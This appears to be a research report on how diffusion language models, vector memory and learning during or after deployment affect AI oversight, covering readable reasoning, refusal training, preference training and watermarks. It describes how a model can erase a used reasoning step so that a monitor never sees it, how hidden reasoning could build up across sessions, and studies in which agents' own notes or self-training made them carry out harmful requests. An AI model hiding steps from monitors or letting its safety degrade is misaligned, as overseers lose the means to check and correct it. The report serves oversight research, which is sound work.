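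Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured the order in which the model first accepts its tokens. On their scale, 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means the order is unrelated to position. Math, code, factual answers and open-ended prose scored between 0.43 and 0.60. Answers in JSON, a rigid data format, scored about zero. The model often accepted a dozen or more tokens at once, and in 380 of 600 answers it reopened at least one accepted token.

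Some of this is easy to follow from the snapshots. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, although most of the answer's words were still uncertain. The final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, the model often starts with the function's name and outline, then writes the main loop, and only later fills in the variables and comments that come before the loop.

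The model can also revise an answer using reasoning that comes later in the text. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer first. By step 4, its top answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and changed the answer to 8. The correct answer is 8 because the squares run from 21² to 28², while 9 would include 400 itself.

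An autoregressive model can't go back and change what it has already written. The technical report gives an example in which Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma had to answer a problem before explaining it, and the correct answer was −25. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the problem, and then had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25, all in five steps. Its finished text contains only −25, so a reader can't see its earlier wrong answers there, while Gemma 4's mistake remains visible.

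This makes the order of the finished text a poor guide to the order of the reasoning. A reader who sees an answer followed by an explanation can't tell whether the explanation helped produce the answer or was added afterward to justify it. The snapshots can help show which happened. If the answer is fixed after one step and the explanation takes many more, the explanation probably played little part in producing the answer. Revision is also unreliable, because the model sometimes keeps an early answer even when its later reasoning supports a different one.

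### Several possible texts at once

In the square-numbers example, before the model reached 9, its predictions at step 3 were split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit answer. The number of digits affected every later word, because a two-digit answer would push the rest of the text one position to the right. By step 4, the two-digit version had almost disappeared.

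Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing. In a simpler form, called token smearing, the model predicts a word such as "bracket" at several neighboring positions before its exact place is clear. Token smearing doesn't appear when each item depends on the one before. When the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which each number is calculated from the last, it couldn't guess more than one number ahead.

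Sequence smearing matters for oversight because a model could in principle develop several plans side by side and output only one of them. The likely tokens at each position would still be visible, but a monitor would have to work out which ones belong together. There is no good evidence yet that DiffusionGemma develops different ideas side by side. The two versions in the example meant much the same thing and differed in spacing, and the researchers looked for a case with clearly different meanings but found no convincing one.

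### A step that disappears from the answer

The most worrying example involves a number sequence similar to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each term depends on earlier ones. The model had to replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". This is difficult because the model needs the 3 to calculate later terms but can't leave it in the answer. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, it would need 2 + 3 to get 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do the task without a chain of thought.

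DiffusionGemma can sometimes replace a token after using it. It often writes the 3 first, uses it to work out the terms that follow, and replaces it with "Gold" once those terms have settled. The calculation depended on the digit, but someone who reads only the final text won't see it. An ordinary transcript still contains every token that the model wrote and then used.

The omission is harmless here because the user asked for it. But the same process could remove a step that a monitor needed to see, such as the reason for choosing one action over another. For now, this could only happen to a step that fits on a single canvas, because only finished text passes to the next one.

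A monitor could catch such steps by reading the snapshots as well. In this example, the 3 was an ordinary token, so no one had to decode a vector to find it. The main obstacle is the amount of text. With 12 steps per canvas, saving just the top token at each position would give a monitor about 12 times as much to read, most of it half-formed. Engels and colleagues didn't test whether reading the snapshots would help a monitor, though they suggest it might make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones.

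In a post about the study, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the researchers say they now understand some of how the model works but still consider it less algorithmically transparent than a comparable autoregressive model.

### Diffusion models that pass only tokens

In other diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, only a sequence of tokens and blanks passes from one step to the next. Redwood Research counts these tokens as readable, so the depth of such a model is close to that of an ordinary transformer. Under the same rule, DiffusionGemma counts as much deeper, even if researchers can decode its vectors, because pretraining never gave those vectors a meaning.

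Models that fill in blanks also tend to leave a clearer record of their reasoning. In the basic form of the method, a token stays in place once the model has written it, so a 3 couldn't later turn into "Gold". DiffusionGemma's developers chose random tokens over blanks partly so that the model could correct its own mistakes, but this also lets it erase steps in its reasoning.

Some of the reasoning stays hidden even when only tokens pass between steps. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that these models also compute predictions for blanks they aren't yet filling. In a Sudoku grid, for example, likely values for the empty cells can help the model choose the next one to write. The paper compares this to latent reasoning. But if only tokens pass between steps, the model must recompute those predictions at each step, so the hidden work can't build up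 across steps.

Redwood suspects that text diffusion will be harder to read than an ordinary chain of thought, even when only tokens carry over between steps, because the reasoning happens all over the canvas and the intermediate drafts are often garbled. It considered setting a limit on how much text a model can produce in one pass and still count as readable. A sentence at a time seemed fine, but 10,000 tokens seemed concerning. DiffusionGemma produces 256 tokens at a time, which is closer to the length of a sentence.

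### Would this work on a more capable model?

Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on how DiffusionGemma was built and trained. The formula for its vectors favors real words, and a design without that step might be much harder to decode. They also think extensive reinforcement learning based only on outcomes could make the vectors more opaque. DiffusionGemma had some reinforcement learning, but it started from a model that already reasoned in English, and its additional training was short.

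That training may even have made the vectors easier to read. It pushed the model toward confident predictions to reduce the number of steps, and when one token has nearly all the probability, the vector is close to that token's own vector. A developer who cared less about speed might get a model that keeps the probability spread over several tokens for more steps.

Redwood calls this kind of research worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects it to work less well as models grow. It also worries more broadly that models able to do a lot of reasoning in vectors will learn to think in less human ways, following several lines of thought at once or using concepts that people don't have. Translating that reasoning into likely words would then miss much of what mattered.

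Results from DiffusionGemma can't settle this, since it is one model at one size, and the decoding experiments on COCONUT and CODI gave mixed results as the models grew. The researchers could also read only part of DiffusionGemma. The logit lens worked on the vectors that pass between steps, but they struggled to get it to work on the middle layers.

Redwood's prediction is easy to test, because cutting the vectors down to a few likely tokens requires no new tools. Engels and colleagues want developers to repeat their checks on each new model of this kind. If a future model did much worse after the cut, it would be relying on something in the vectors that those tokens don't express.

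## Training methods that need token probabilities and word order

The usual forms of preference training need the exact probability of a whole answer. A model that writes one token at a time provides this with almost no extra computation, but a text diffusion model does not. Refusal training and watermarking depend in other ways on the order in which a model writes tokens.

### The probability of a whole answer

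An autoregressive model $\pi$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Running the network once on a finished answer gives a probability for every token at every position, which is enough to compute the whole sum.

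In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to maximize

$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{exact}} - \underbrace{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{exact}}\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and the labels mark each term that needs the exact probability of a whole answer. The part in brackets is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

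Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. For the model that best meets the goal above, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is very hard to calculate, but it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore train directly on pairs of answers, with the loss

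$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{exact}} - \underbrace{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{exact}}\big] - \beta\big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{exact}} - \underbrace{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{exact}}\big]\Big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and people prefer "Ask a pharmacist" to "Yes, probably". Each answer has three tokens, counting the comma:

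| Answer | Original model | Model in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 2 |
| "Yes, probably" | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05 | 0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or 0.69. The function $\sigma$ turns this into two thirds, so the loss is 0.41. Before training, both ratios were 1, so the loss was 0.69.

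These formulas don't involve attention, so they apply unchanged to Mamba. A model that reasons in vectors still has exact probabilities for the words it writes, but usually not for the vectors, because it calculates them instead of drawing them at random.

### Why a diffusion model has no cheap exact probability

LLaDA can fill in the blanks of an answer in many orders, and the probability of the finished text depends on all of them. A three-token answer has six possible orders even if the model fills one blank at a time, and a 100-token answer has more than $10^{157}$. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the exact calculation as intractable.

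Developers instead use a lower bound, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Suppose a model filling in a two-token answer is equally likely to fill either blank first. If filling the left one first gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and filling the right one first gives it 0.1, the true probability is the average, 0.25. The ELBO averages the logarithms of 0.4 and 0.1, which gives log 0.2, lower than the true value of log 0.25. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The advantage of the ELBO is that a few random samples give an unbiased estimate of it.

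For LLaDA, the bound is

$$B(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\ \text{blank}} \log p(y_k \mid y^{(t)}, x)\right] \le \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

To take one sample, the software picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and blanks each token of the finished answer with probability $t$, which gives $y^{(t)}$. The model predicts the blanked tokens in one pass. The software adds up the log-probabilities the model assigned to the original tokens in those positions and divides the sum by $t$.

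### Preference training with an estimated bound

Developers of image generators faced this problem first. An image diffusion model can reach the same picture through many sequences of noisy versions. Diffusion-DPO, which *RealDPO* (2025) credits to Wallace and colleagues, replaces the exact loss with a bound. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the bound splits the calculation into separate denoising steps, which ordinary diffusion training already handles.

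*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did much the same for text, replacing all four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with the bound. The main difficulty is that estimates of the bound are noisy. In the medicine example, if the estimate for "Ask a pharmacist" under the model in training is too low by 2 on the log scale, the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.86, as if training had made the model worse. Errors in the other direction don't fully cancel this out, because the loss is curved.

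Zhu and colleagues proved that the random and systematic errors in the loss stay small if the number inside $\sigma$ has a low variance. They reduced the variance by taking eight samples for each estimate, using a different value of $t$ for each sample, and blanking the same tokens for the model being trained and the frozen copy. Using the same blanks helps because a set that is unusually hard to fill in lowers both estimates, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the error.

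| Samples per estimate | Same blanks for both models | Variance | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1% | 50.6% |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8% | 51.2% |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3% | 52.4% |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0% | 47.0% |

The version with eight samples became LLaDA 1.5. After training on 350,000 preference pairs, it scored 4.7 points higher than the original LLaDA on GSM8K, 4.0 points higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and only 0.1 points higher on the conversation test MT-Bench. Eight samples take about eight times as much computation as one, but the preference training still used less than 0.5% as much computation as pretraining.

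Preference training seems to tolerate a lot of noise. Using separate blanks raised the variance about a thousandfold, but the GSM8K score fell by less than a point, and the score on Arena-Hard, another test of answer quality, rose. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which scaled diffusion models to 100 billion parameters, used 1.5 million preference pairs and only one sample per estimate. With that many pairs, much of the noise probably averages out.

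The method therefore carries over with modest overhead, at least for general usefulness. The LLaDA 1.5 benchmarks cover math, science, code and answer quality, but not whether preference training makes a diffusion model refuse harmful requests as reliably as it does an autoregressive one.

### Reinforcement learning with a rough estimate

Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt because the model keeps writing new answers and the software has to score them again after each update. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To keep each update small, the software compares every token's probability before and after the update. Training usually also penalizes the model for drifting from the original.

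LLaDA's developers estimated log-probabilities with 128 samples, which Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, considered too slow and memory-hungry for this kind of training. Their alternative blanks the entire answer, predicts every token in a single pass and treats the predictions as independent:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \sum_k \log p(y_k \mid x', \text{all blanks})$$

Here $x'$ is the prompt with some tokens blanked at random. The researchers changed the blanks at each update, which gave the model a slightly different version of the same question and let them make more updates from each batch of answers. The approximation is crude because it scores "pharmacist" without showing the model the words "Ask a".

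LLaDA's accuracy still improved when the researchers trained it on 1,000 worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. With answers of up to 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 38.6% on the harder MATH500, and from 6.7% to 16.7% on small Sudoku puzzles. These gains are probably at the upper end of what to expect, since the team trained a separate model for each task and reported the best of several saved versions.

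Later methods mostly returned to the bound. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) calculates it for many blocks of text in parallel, which allowed reinforcement learning on longer texts and at a larger scale. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also supports using the bound, based on research on image models. It found that the choice of loss function mattered little, but that training reached a target score up to 4.68 times as fast when probabilities were estimated with the bound as it did with a method that followed whole denoising paths.

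But Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDSD* that the bound is a flawed substitute for the true log-probability in reinforcement learning. It can be well below the true value, and the gap can distort the comparison between the old and new models. The bound also assumes that tokens are blanked out at random, while the software that generates answers usually starts by filling in the tokens the model is most confident about. Training therefore adjusts a slightly different process from the one that generates answers, and this mismatch has sometimes made training collapse.

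Their method avoids probabilities of whole answers. It takes the old model's predictions for a partly blanked answer and shifts them according to how good the finished answer was:

$$\log p^*(y \mid y^{(t)}) = \log p_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid y^{(t)}) + \psi A(y) - c$$

$A(y)$ is how far the answer's reward was above or below average, $\psi$ sets the strength of the shift, and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The full version also pulls the model toward its original predictions. The model in training then learns to match $p^*$, and a change to the loss removes the need to calculate $c$. The method improved accuracy over the best earlier methods that used the bound, by up to 19.6% on planning tasks with Dream and by 0.6% to 5% with LLaDA.

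Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) also avoid using the probability of the whole answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, they treat each denoising step as a decision and estimate how much that step contributed to the reward.

For safety, the drift penalty may matter more than the gains in accuracy. The penalty is meant to limit the model's drift toward answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. If the penalty depends on a rough estimate, the model could drift further than the developers realize. None of these studies tests for that directly.

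### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The formula for an answer's probability also shows that safety training can take a shortcut, making a whole answer less likely by lowering only the probability of its first word. In the medicine example, "Yes, probably" became half as likely only because "Yes" did. Once the model has written "Yes", it is as likely as before to continue with ", probably".

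Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training takes much the same shortcut. They collected 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in an answer, they gave the same preceding text to a safety-trained model and to its base version, which had no safety training, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

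$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models' token probabilities match. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, $D_k$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

In a second experiment, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In ordinary writing, a refusal usually follows such an opening, so the base model had already learned to continue with one.

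Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin by helping with something harmful and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would write after a different opening.

To add the missing examples, they trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. This made the model differ from its base version much further into an answer. When an answer had already started harmfully, the original model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for the retrained model. The retrained model was only slightly less useful on ordinary requests.

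The researchers also tried protecting the first five tokens during further training. Ordinary training on a summarization dataset raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, even though the data was harmless. With a stronger penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training also affects later parts of an answer. Between token positions 20 and 100, it suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. Writing from left to right makes the shortcut possible, but better training can apparently avoid much of it.

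### Safety training when words come in any order

A diffusion model doesn't necessarily generate the first word of an answer first. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked both when refusal words were generated in LLaDA and Dream and where they appeared in the text. "Sorry" and "can't" still came mostly within the first 8% of denoising steps and near the start of the text.

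The team then placed a short refusal in the blank answer before the base version of LLaDA began to fill in the rest. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 86% without the refusal to 8% when it came at the start, 35% in the middle, and 42% three quarters of the way through. Even a late refusal can change the text before it, because LLaDA's attention runs in both directions. The real effect may be smaller, since an automated judge could be more likely to rate an answer as safe if it contains a refusal anywhere.

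Timing also mattered, since fixing a single refusal word in place after about the eighth step did little to make the base models safer.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the model's top choice for some position at some point, but the model kept one only 4% of the time. This signal to refuse lasted about 7 steps in unsafe answers, compared with 21 in safe ones.

Wang and colleagues used this to build a defense that needs no training. If a refusal word stays likely enough for three early steps in a row, and clearly more likely than words such as "Sure", the software fixes it in place. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream, with almost no change in math scores. The defense helps, but LLaDA still gives unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of the requests, so it needs better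 training as well.

Researchers disagree about which part of the answer this training should focus on. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, conclude that the middle tokens matter more for a diffusion model's safety than the first ones, and use reinforcement learning to align the middle of the answer with refusals. This seems to conflict with the experiment above, in which a refusal had the most effect at the start. Both could be right if a refusal at the start is the best way to change an answer, but safety training leaves the most gaps in the middle.

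Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, blank random parts of harmful answers and train the model to predict an end-of-text marker wherever harmful content would go, so they don't have to choose a position. In tests against attacks designed for diffusion models, this cut the attacks' success rate from over 80% to 1.3% for LLaDA and to zero for Dream. The model can also begin an answer and stop partway if it turns harmful. Like Qi and colleagues' repair, the method teaches a model to recover from an answer that is already harmful. Such training is more natural for diffusion models, because they already learn from text with random gaps.

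### Watermarks that depend on the preceding words

A watermark lets a company check later whether its model wrote a text. In the most widely studied kind, the software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary, often a quarter of it, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The green tokens change at every position, so readers don't notice a pattern. A detector with the key counts how many tokens are green and calculates

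$$z = \frac{k - \gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)n}}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are green and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. In a 200-token text with $\gamma = 0.25$, chance alone would give about 50 green tokens. If there are 80, $z$ is 4.9, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The scheme requires the preceding tokens to exist when the model chooses the next one. Kim, An and Han (2026) found in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* that when LLaDA generates text in its default order, it chooses 39% of its tokens while at least one of the two preceding tokens is still blank.

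The simplest fix is to watermark only the tokens whose preceding tokens are already in place. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaDA and Dream in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts caught only 49% to 83% of watermarked ones, depending on the model and settings.

Their redesigned watermark caught 99%. When the previous token is blank, it uses the model's current guesses about that token to work out which candidates are likely to be green. It also favors candidates that are likely to make the next token green. If the preceding token alone decides which tokens are green, the new probabilities are

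$$q_t \propto p_t \, \exp(\delta\, G^\top p_{t-1}) \, \exp(\delta\, G\, p_{t+1})$$

where $p_t$ holds the model's original probabilities at position $t$, $G$ is a table showing which tokens are green after each possible token, and $\delta$ sets the watermark's strength. For an autoregressive model, this reduces to the standard scheme. The detector stays the same because it sees only the finished text, where all the preceding tokens are known. The watermark had some cost: with the previous token as context, LLaDA's average benchmark score fell from 59.4% to 56.0%.

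Those tests filled the blanks in random order. Kim and colleagues tested the same watermark in LLaDA's default order, which produces better text, and compared it with their own version:

| Watermark | Detected, weak setting | Detected, strong setting | Quality out of 10, strong setting | Answers that repeat themselves, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.12 | 19.3% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 51.3% | 96.0% | 8.62 | 26.3% |
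| Kim and colleagues | 69.5% | 96.2% | 9.32 | 14.3% |

The weak and strong settings are $\delta = 2$ and $\delta = 4$, again with 1% false alarms. The older watermark rewards a green token even when the same pair of tokens has already appeared. The detector counts each pair only once, so this encourages repetition without making the text easier to detect. Kim and colleagues removed the reward for repeated pairs. They also trained a small network to predict how each candidate token would change the model's predictions for its neighbors, and grouped the vocabulary so that likely alternatives fall in the same group less often.

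A watermark can also avoid relying on preceding tokens. *A Watermark for Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark built from recurring patterns of favored tokens and tested on models that write out of order, including one that designs proteins. Gloaguen and colleagues found that this watermark was harder to detect than their own at the same text quality.

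Gloaguen and colleagues' method still has practical limits. *LR-DWM* (2026) points out that it adds computation at each step and doesn't work when the software always picks the most likely token, because the method needs some randomness to influence. False alarms look manageable so far. *TANGO* (2026) ran another diffusion watermark's detector on 500 human-written texts and flagged none, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.74%.

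A watermark for DiffusionGemma would also have to survive the model's revisions to tokens it has already accepted, because the detector receives only the finished text.

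## Text memory and fixed weights

DiffusionGemma passes only finished text from one canvas to the next. Most AI agents likewise keep their notes and messages in text, and their weights stay fixed between releases.

Audits rely on both text memory and fixed weights. If an agent deletes a customer's files, an investigator can read the notes it wrote beforehand. If a model refused dangerous requests in tests before its release, the company has some reason to expect the released copy to refuse them too, because the weights are identical.

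In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat memory as one of five sources of evidence about what AI systems are doing. In a summary that covers only the most likely and most severe threats to oversight, Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for problems.

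The alternatives differ in what they keep and who can read it:

| Design | What it keeps | Who can read it | Checks that suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes and messages | Words | People, monitors and other models | Tests before release |
| Vector memory | Activations from earlier sessions | The model, and people only through decoding tools | Log review, incident investigation, tests before release |
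| Messages in vectors | Activations from other agents | The receiving model, and people only through decoding tools | Log review, incident investigation |
| Test-time training | Weight changes that last for one task | Nobody directly | Tests before release, monitoring of written reasoning, some probes |
| Continual learning | Weight changes that last | Nobody directly | Tests before release, incident investigation, probes |

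### Text memory can change behavior too

Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behavior. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's output $y$ as a random draw that depends on the input $x$ and on a state $z$:

$$y \sim p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

The state at any turn of a session includes the conversation so far, any saved notes and the weights. Tests before release mostly cover the starting state, but after release the state moves away from it, even if only the notes change.

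In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's notes can change its behavior. Their coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down general strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests in a test of harmful coding. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

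Because these notes are text, a developer can read them, delete them and rerun the test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI systems that learn after release, argues that readable memories would usefully add to monitoring, since they show what an agent knows as well as what it is thinking at the moment. A filter could also check the notes an agent kept as well as its inputs.

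An agent with text memory is still harder to test than a model without memory. According to the essay, a tester could write a fake memory as long as a real one, but would find it much harder to imitate months of events in which each depends on earlier ones. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned by copying a few files, without stealing any weights.

### Memory made of vectors

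A model with vector memory saves activations in one session and takes them as input in a later one. The log would show that the model had saved something, but an investigator would need a probe or a lens to find out what the activations meant. Some vector memories would be easier to work with, such as those in a method called Cartridges, where the stored activations correspond to a specific piece of text that people can read.

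The bigger problem is that hidden reasoning can build up across sessions, because each session can start from the vector that the last one saved. Even with only one pass through the network per session, 1,000 sessions would allow a chain of unreadable computation as long as 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors, and the network's design sets no limit on the chain's length.

This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no fixed limit for such a model. They say one could calculate a limit from the number of times the model writes to memory, but that it would probably be too high to reassure anyone.

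Redwood Research considers a vector memory somewhat less worrying than COCONUT, where the loop runs at every reasoning step. Redwood also describes an alternative rule that would ignore very slow loops, such as those with one step per day or week. This rule seems too lenient for an agent that works on its own for months, because a plan that develops slowly can still be dangerous.

### Agents that exchange internal states

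Agents could also send each other activations instead of sentences. A monitor reading the group's messages would then receive only numbers, and an investigator might not be able to tell which agent had suggested a harmful action and which had agreed to it. If one agent's activations feed into a second agent's work, and the second's into a third's, the unreadable computation runs through all three. Redwood's measure therefore counts the longest such chain across the whole group.

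A vector memory that many agents share would combine both problems. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through such a memory. Testing a fresh copy wouldn't reveal them, because the copy would pick them up only after it connected to the shared memory.

### Weights that change during a task

Test-time training stores information in the weights themselves. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a transformer whose attention layers reach back only 8,000 tokens. To keep information from earlier in the text, the model trains on what it reads. After each block of 1,000 tokens, it updates its weights to predict that block better:

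$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in \text{block } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ holds the weights after block $i$, $b$ is the number of tokens in a block, and $\ell_t$ is the error in predicting token $t$. The gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by $\eta$.

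Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network change. Each layer in that quarter also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Beforehand, the developers use meta-learning: they run the same updates on training texts and adjust the starting weights so that the updates help as much as possible.

Companies would have a practical reason to use this method, which Tandon and colleagues call TTT-E2E. At 3 billion parameters, it kept pace with full attention as texts grew longer, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet did not, and it ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention on texts of 128,000 tokens.

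The model also trains on its own writing once it has produced enough to fill a block. People can still read that writing, but not what the update stored from it in the weights. An investigator with the full text and the starting weights could rerun the updates and recover the changed model, though this wouldn't explain what the new weights do.

Probes in the first three quarters of the network should work as before because nothing changes there, but they couldn't detect anything that the new weights add later. A probe in the last quarter would be reading activations from weights that didn't exist when researchers trained the probe.

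Some evidence suggests that updates like these weaken safety training. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) trained chat models on each harmful request before the models answered it. On average, this raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in ten tries from 4% to 17%, though the largest models barely changed. None of the models had meta-learning to prepare them for the updates, so TTT-E2E could do better or worse.

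### Why the timing of an update matters

Redwood counts weight updates during a task toward a model's opaque serial depth, but not ordinary training between tasks. All training sends information back through the network in a form people can't read, so counting all of it would give every model an enormous depth. Redwood treats training between tasks, including training on user data after release, as something the company does to the model, separate from the model's reasoning.

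A weight update during a task is different because it can carry unfinished work forward. In the extreme case, a system could write its last layer's activations into weights that the first layer uses for the next token, which would amount to reasoning in vectors.

Redwood thinks most test-time training is much less worrying than COCONUT and accepts that another definition might exempt the simplest kind, in which a model just trains on the text it is given. It is more concerned about TTT-E2E, because meta-learning sends error signals back through the weight updates and so directly trains the model to store things that will be useful later. Even then, Redwood expects the danger to be considerably smaller than with full recurrence unless updates are very frequent. TTT-E2E makes about 128 updates over 128,000 tokens.

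It could become hard to tell where one task ends and the next begins. If an agent worked on one project for months and its weights changed every night, the nightly updates could carry its plans forward much as updates during a task would.

### Learning between sessions

In continual learning, the weight changes remain after the task ends. New training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that this remains a problem in modern language models.

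A model can lose its safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that two 7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests more often after training on harmless data, such as math problems or code. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting and tests continual learning methods to prevent it.

The same thing can happen when a model creates its own training tasks. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models this way for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually over the whole run. They also studied an agent that operates a computer, which avoided phishing websites before its self-training but not afterward. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can easily miss a gradual decline, so the comparison should include the original model.

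Ideally, developers would test a system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and each user's copy learns separately. They propose letting copies learn in simulated settings before release to map how their behavior might change, then using monitors that forecast changes in the released copies. Updates can also make existing monitors outdated, because a monitor tuned on the model as first released may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to do properly and miss new kinds of misbehavior.

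*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release models whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable. The essay calls it plausible that they would keep such models mostly in-house and sell tested snapshots unless open-source competition or regulatory pressure pushed them to do otherwise, but it doesn't say how likely this is. Customers would then still get fixed weights, while the company's own staff would work with a model that had changed since its last full test.

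Taylor recommends that developers keep memory in text where possible and save logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate incidents. For a model that keeps learning, those logs would also have to include the weights from the time of the incident, or enough information to rebuild them. Otherwise investigators would be examining a different model from the one that caused the harm.

### Do probes survive new weights?

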